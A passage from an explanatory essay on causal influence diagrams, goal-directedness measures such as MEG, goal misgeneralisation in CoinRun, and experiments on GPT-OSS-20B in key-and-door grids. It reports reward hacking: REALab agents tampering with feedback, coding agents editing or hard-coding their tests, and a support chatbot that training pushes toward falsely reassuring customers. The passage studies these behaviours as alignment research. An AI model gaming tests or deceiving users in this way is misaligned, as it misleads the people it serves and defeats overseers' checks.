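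For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69.

A system's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero for any utility its decisions can't affect, so a diagram with no path from the decision to the utility predicts a score of zero. An instrumental control incentive on a variable does not guarantee a high score for that variable, because the agent may want it to take different values at different times. A driver controls the steering wheel, for example, but has no favourite angle for it. MacDermott and colleagues prove a lower bound on the score in one special case. If a set of variables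 blocks every path between the decision and a later target, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. A recommender that pursues next month's clicks would therefore score at least as high for the variables that carry its influence to those clicks as for the clicks themselves.

They tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 squares where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to four and measured the optimal policy each time. One score used the true reward, and the other let a small neural network search for whichever utility best explained the behaviour:

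| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covered a wide area, the agent still headed for the nearest goal squares. This behaviour was optimal for the true reward, but a utility function that rewarded only those nearest squares predicted it better. An observer would therefore have inferred a narrower goal than the true one.

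MEG also depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. Any policy that never randomises is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking it. MEG would be zero here because every policy earns the same utility, but a zero score doesn't show what the mouse would do if it had a choice. They also ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. Each of these goals fits the same behaviour but would put a different utility in the diagram.

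Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues would accept much of this, since they base MEG on Dennett's intentional stance. The objection matters more for predictions about new situations, where utility functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can give different predictions.

### Acting without an incentive

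An agent may control a variable out of habit even when the diagram shows that it has nothing to gain from doing so. An experiment with keys shows how often a language model can do this.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids drawn in text. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model picked up the key in all 100 runs. In another, they removed the door but left the key. The model picked up the key in 17% of those runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key.

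Arghal and colleagues did not set out to test influence diagrams, but removing the door from their grid cuts the diagram's path from getting the key to reaching the goal. The model's rate of collecting the key fell from 100% to 17%, which is what we'd expect if it mostly collected the key to open the door. A diagram of the task can't explain why the model still collected the key 17% of the time.

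In a third grid, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A diagram makes no prediction when two policies earn the same reward, so other influences, such as what the model learned about keys in training, can determine which policy it follows. A designer who has removed a harmful incentive therefore has reason to check that the behaviour has gone too.

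### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

The diagrams usually put the training reward in the utility node. But *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that pursue reward for its own sake. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward.

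In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot may work out that the button controls its training. But it has never been rewarded for pressing the button, so training has not strengthened any tendency to press it. And if the robot has come to care about tidying up, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because rewarding itself for pressing buttons would make it tidy less in future. A diagram of the same setup still admits an ICI on the button, because it has a path from the robot's action through the button to the reward.

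Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. He also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue it.

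Some algorithms have been proven to converge to the policy with the most reward, which would include pressing the button. Turner considers the proofs irrelevant to real agents because they require conditions such as trying every action often enough. In 2023 he added that his essay is about policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response, the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner agrees that it is the target for AIXI, an idealised agent defined as maximising reward.

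The best-known evidence that an agent can learn a goal other than its reward comes from work on *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a clear case in 2022 in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

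We can draw a diagram of CoinRun with either "got the coin" or "reached the end" as the utility. In the training levels, the same policy does best under both diagrams, so the agent's training could not settle which one would describe its later behaviour. The diagram with the real reward, getting the coin, correctly shows what training favoured. It gives the wrong answer for the new levels because the agent had stopped learning and was no longer being scored on coins.

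The developers of the diagrams can reply that an incentive describes the pressure that training puts on a policy, not the goal the policy ends up with. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues call incentives some of the key forces that shape behaviour, and they list computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm among the others. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes optimisation during training from the optimisation an agent does when it acts. After a system stops learning, only the second continues. If a system keeps learning after deployment, both continue, so the training reward still matters.

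This reply seems right, but it narrows what a diagram can predict. The diagram shows which behaviours training will strengthen *if the agent tries them*. The agents in REALab could easily bump into the blocks that stored their feedback, so ordinary reinforcement learning taught them to tamper. Turner's robot avoids the button only if it hasn't pressed it during training, and he advises keeping the button out of its reach until it understands what pressing would do. The two sides therefore disagree less about training than about what happens afterwards, when the diagram's utility node should contain the agent's learned goal and we can no longer read that goal off the reward.

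Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He has since said that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, because reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking by itself. A model that hard-codes the answers to its tests is hacking its reward, but on his account it isn't necessarily seeking reward for its own sake.

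### When the diagram is wrong

A diagram can also mislead because one node covers too much. Suppose a support chatbot earns 1 whenever a customer says that their problem is solved. Its designer draws

reply → customer's situation → reward.

The ICI on the customer's situation looks like just what the company wants. But that node combines two things, whether the problem is solved and whether the customer thinks it is. If we separate them, there are two paths:

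reply → problem solved → customer's belief → reward,

reply → customer's belief → reward.

The node had hidden the second path. Suppose a genuine attempt solves 60% of problems, while confident reassurance solves none but convinces 90% of customers long enough to get a good rating. Training then favours reassurance. The first diagram had no false arrows and correctly showed an incentive, but it didn't show which part of the customer's situation the chatbot would change.

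A missing arrow can make a diagram rule out an incentive that exists. For example, grading a coding agent with a frozen copy of its tests removes the incentive to tamper with tests only if the agent can't edit the copy. If it can, and the designer has left out the arrow from the agent's actions to the copy, the diagram will wrongly show no incentive to edit the copy.

Effects that arise only from a combination of causes are easy to leave out of a diagram. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) sets out rules for how people's preferences should reflect their causal knowledge, which apply only if the graph includes every effect that two variables share. For example, someone may see no connection between their medication and their orange juice until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Similarly, the designers of a recommender could miss a harm that its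 posts and notifications cause only in combination if they checked each separately.

Designers can't avoid the problem by working without a causal model. Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue that it is impossible to infer most types of incentive without one. They also acknowledge that graphical analysis of response incentives gives only a yes-or-no answer. The path criterion for an instrumental control incentive has the same limitation.

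A fixed graph also works poorly when causal relations change. If an agent meets some grids with a locked door and some without, a single graph for all of them must include the path from the key to the goal, so it admits an ICI on the key even in grids where the key is useless. The designer can draw a separate graph for each kind of grid, but only if they know in advance which kinds the agent will meet.

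The causal relations may change because other agents are adapting. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that each decide where to go while taking the other's move into account. The arrows between their decisions form a loop, which a causal influence diagram can't contain. Researchers using diagrams for several agents avoid the loop by looking for an equilibrium, in which neither mouse could do better by changing its policy alone. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation needed to find an equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and conclude that causal influence diagrams fail beyond toy examples.

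That conclusion is too strong for the path criterion, which requires no equilibrium and takes little time to check even in a large graph. It is a fairer criticism of predictions about what agents will do. A recommender's users, its competitors and the people who write its posts all react to its policy, and the single-decision criterion is unreliable when other parts of the system adapt.

### Testing intentions by intervention

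When the diagram leaves it unclear what an agent is trying to achieve, an experimenter can intervene on the outcome and watch how the agent responds. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a definition of intention for this purpose, building on an earlier test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Both depend on whether another policy would do just as well if the outcome were guaranteed. Ward and colleagues used their definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement-learning agents and language models from their behaviour.

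To apply this to a coding agent that edits its own tests, the experimenter could guarantee that the code will pass whatever the agent does, and make sure the agent knows it. If the agent then stops editing the tests, it was probably editing them to make the code pass. If it continues, it may have another reason, or it may not have understood the change. The experiment therefore works only on agents that can adapt to the guarantee, either from what they observe or through more training.

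Arghal and colleagues' second grid works similarly, since removing the door guarantees the open route that the key would otherwise provide. A diagram of the first grid shows only that the model could collect the key to open that route, but the change in its behaviour between the two grids suggests that this was its reason for doing so.

### What capable agents must have learned

An agent can respond sensibly to changes in how the variables in its environment behave only if it has learned something about cause and effect. Richens and Everitt prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider an agent that finds the best policy under a wide range of such changes. For almost all environments that meet their conditions, we could work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables upstream of the utility from the agent's policies alone. If the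 agent is only nearly optimal, we could recover an approximate model.

The theorem requires that the best decision depend on how the environment behaves. It also requires that the decision not affect any of the other variables that the utility depends on. A diagnostic system can meet the second condition because its diagnosis doesn't change whether the patient has the illness, but a recommender that changes its users' opinions can't. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases in which an agent has an ICI on some part of the world between its decision and its utility.

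In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem, which does allow actions to change the world. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the agent can see the current state. The agent must also achieve a wide range of multi-step goals at close to the best possible success rate. We can then recover the probabilities of moving between states from the agent's choices alone, with greater accuracy if the agent can handle longer goals. An agent that is good only at immediate goals need not contain a model of these probabilities.

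Neither theorem shows what a trained agent will try to achieve. An agent that knows how posts change opinions can exploit that path, but it might equally use the knowledge to avoid exploiting it. The theorems also concern agents that succeed across many changes or many goals, and a system trained for one narrow task may not be like that.

An agent may also have learned something false about the world. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that seems to indicate a different goal may therefore come from an error in the map.

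*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it, assuming that a world model guides the agent. These bounds limit how precisely anyone can predict the agent's behaviour from behavioural data alone. In CoinRun, for example, we couldn't tell whether the agent was heading for the coin or the end of the level by watching ordinary levels, however many we watched, because the coin is at the end of each one.
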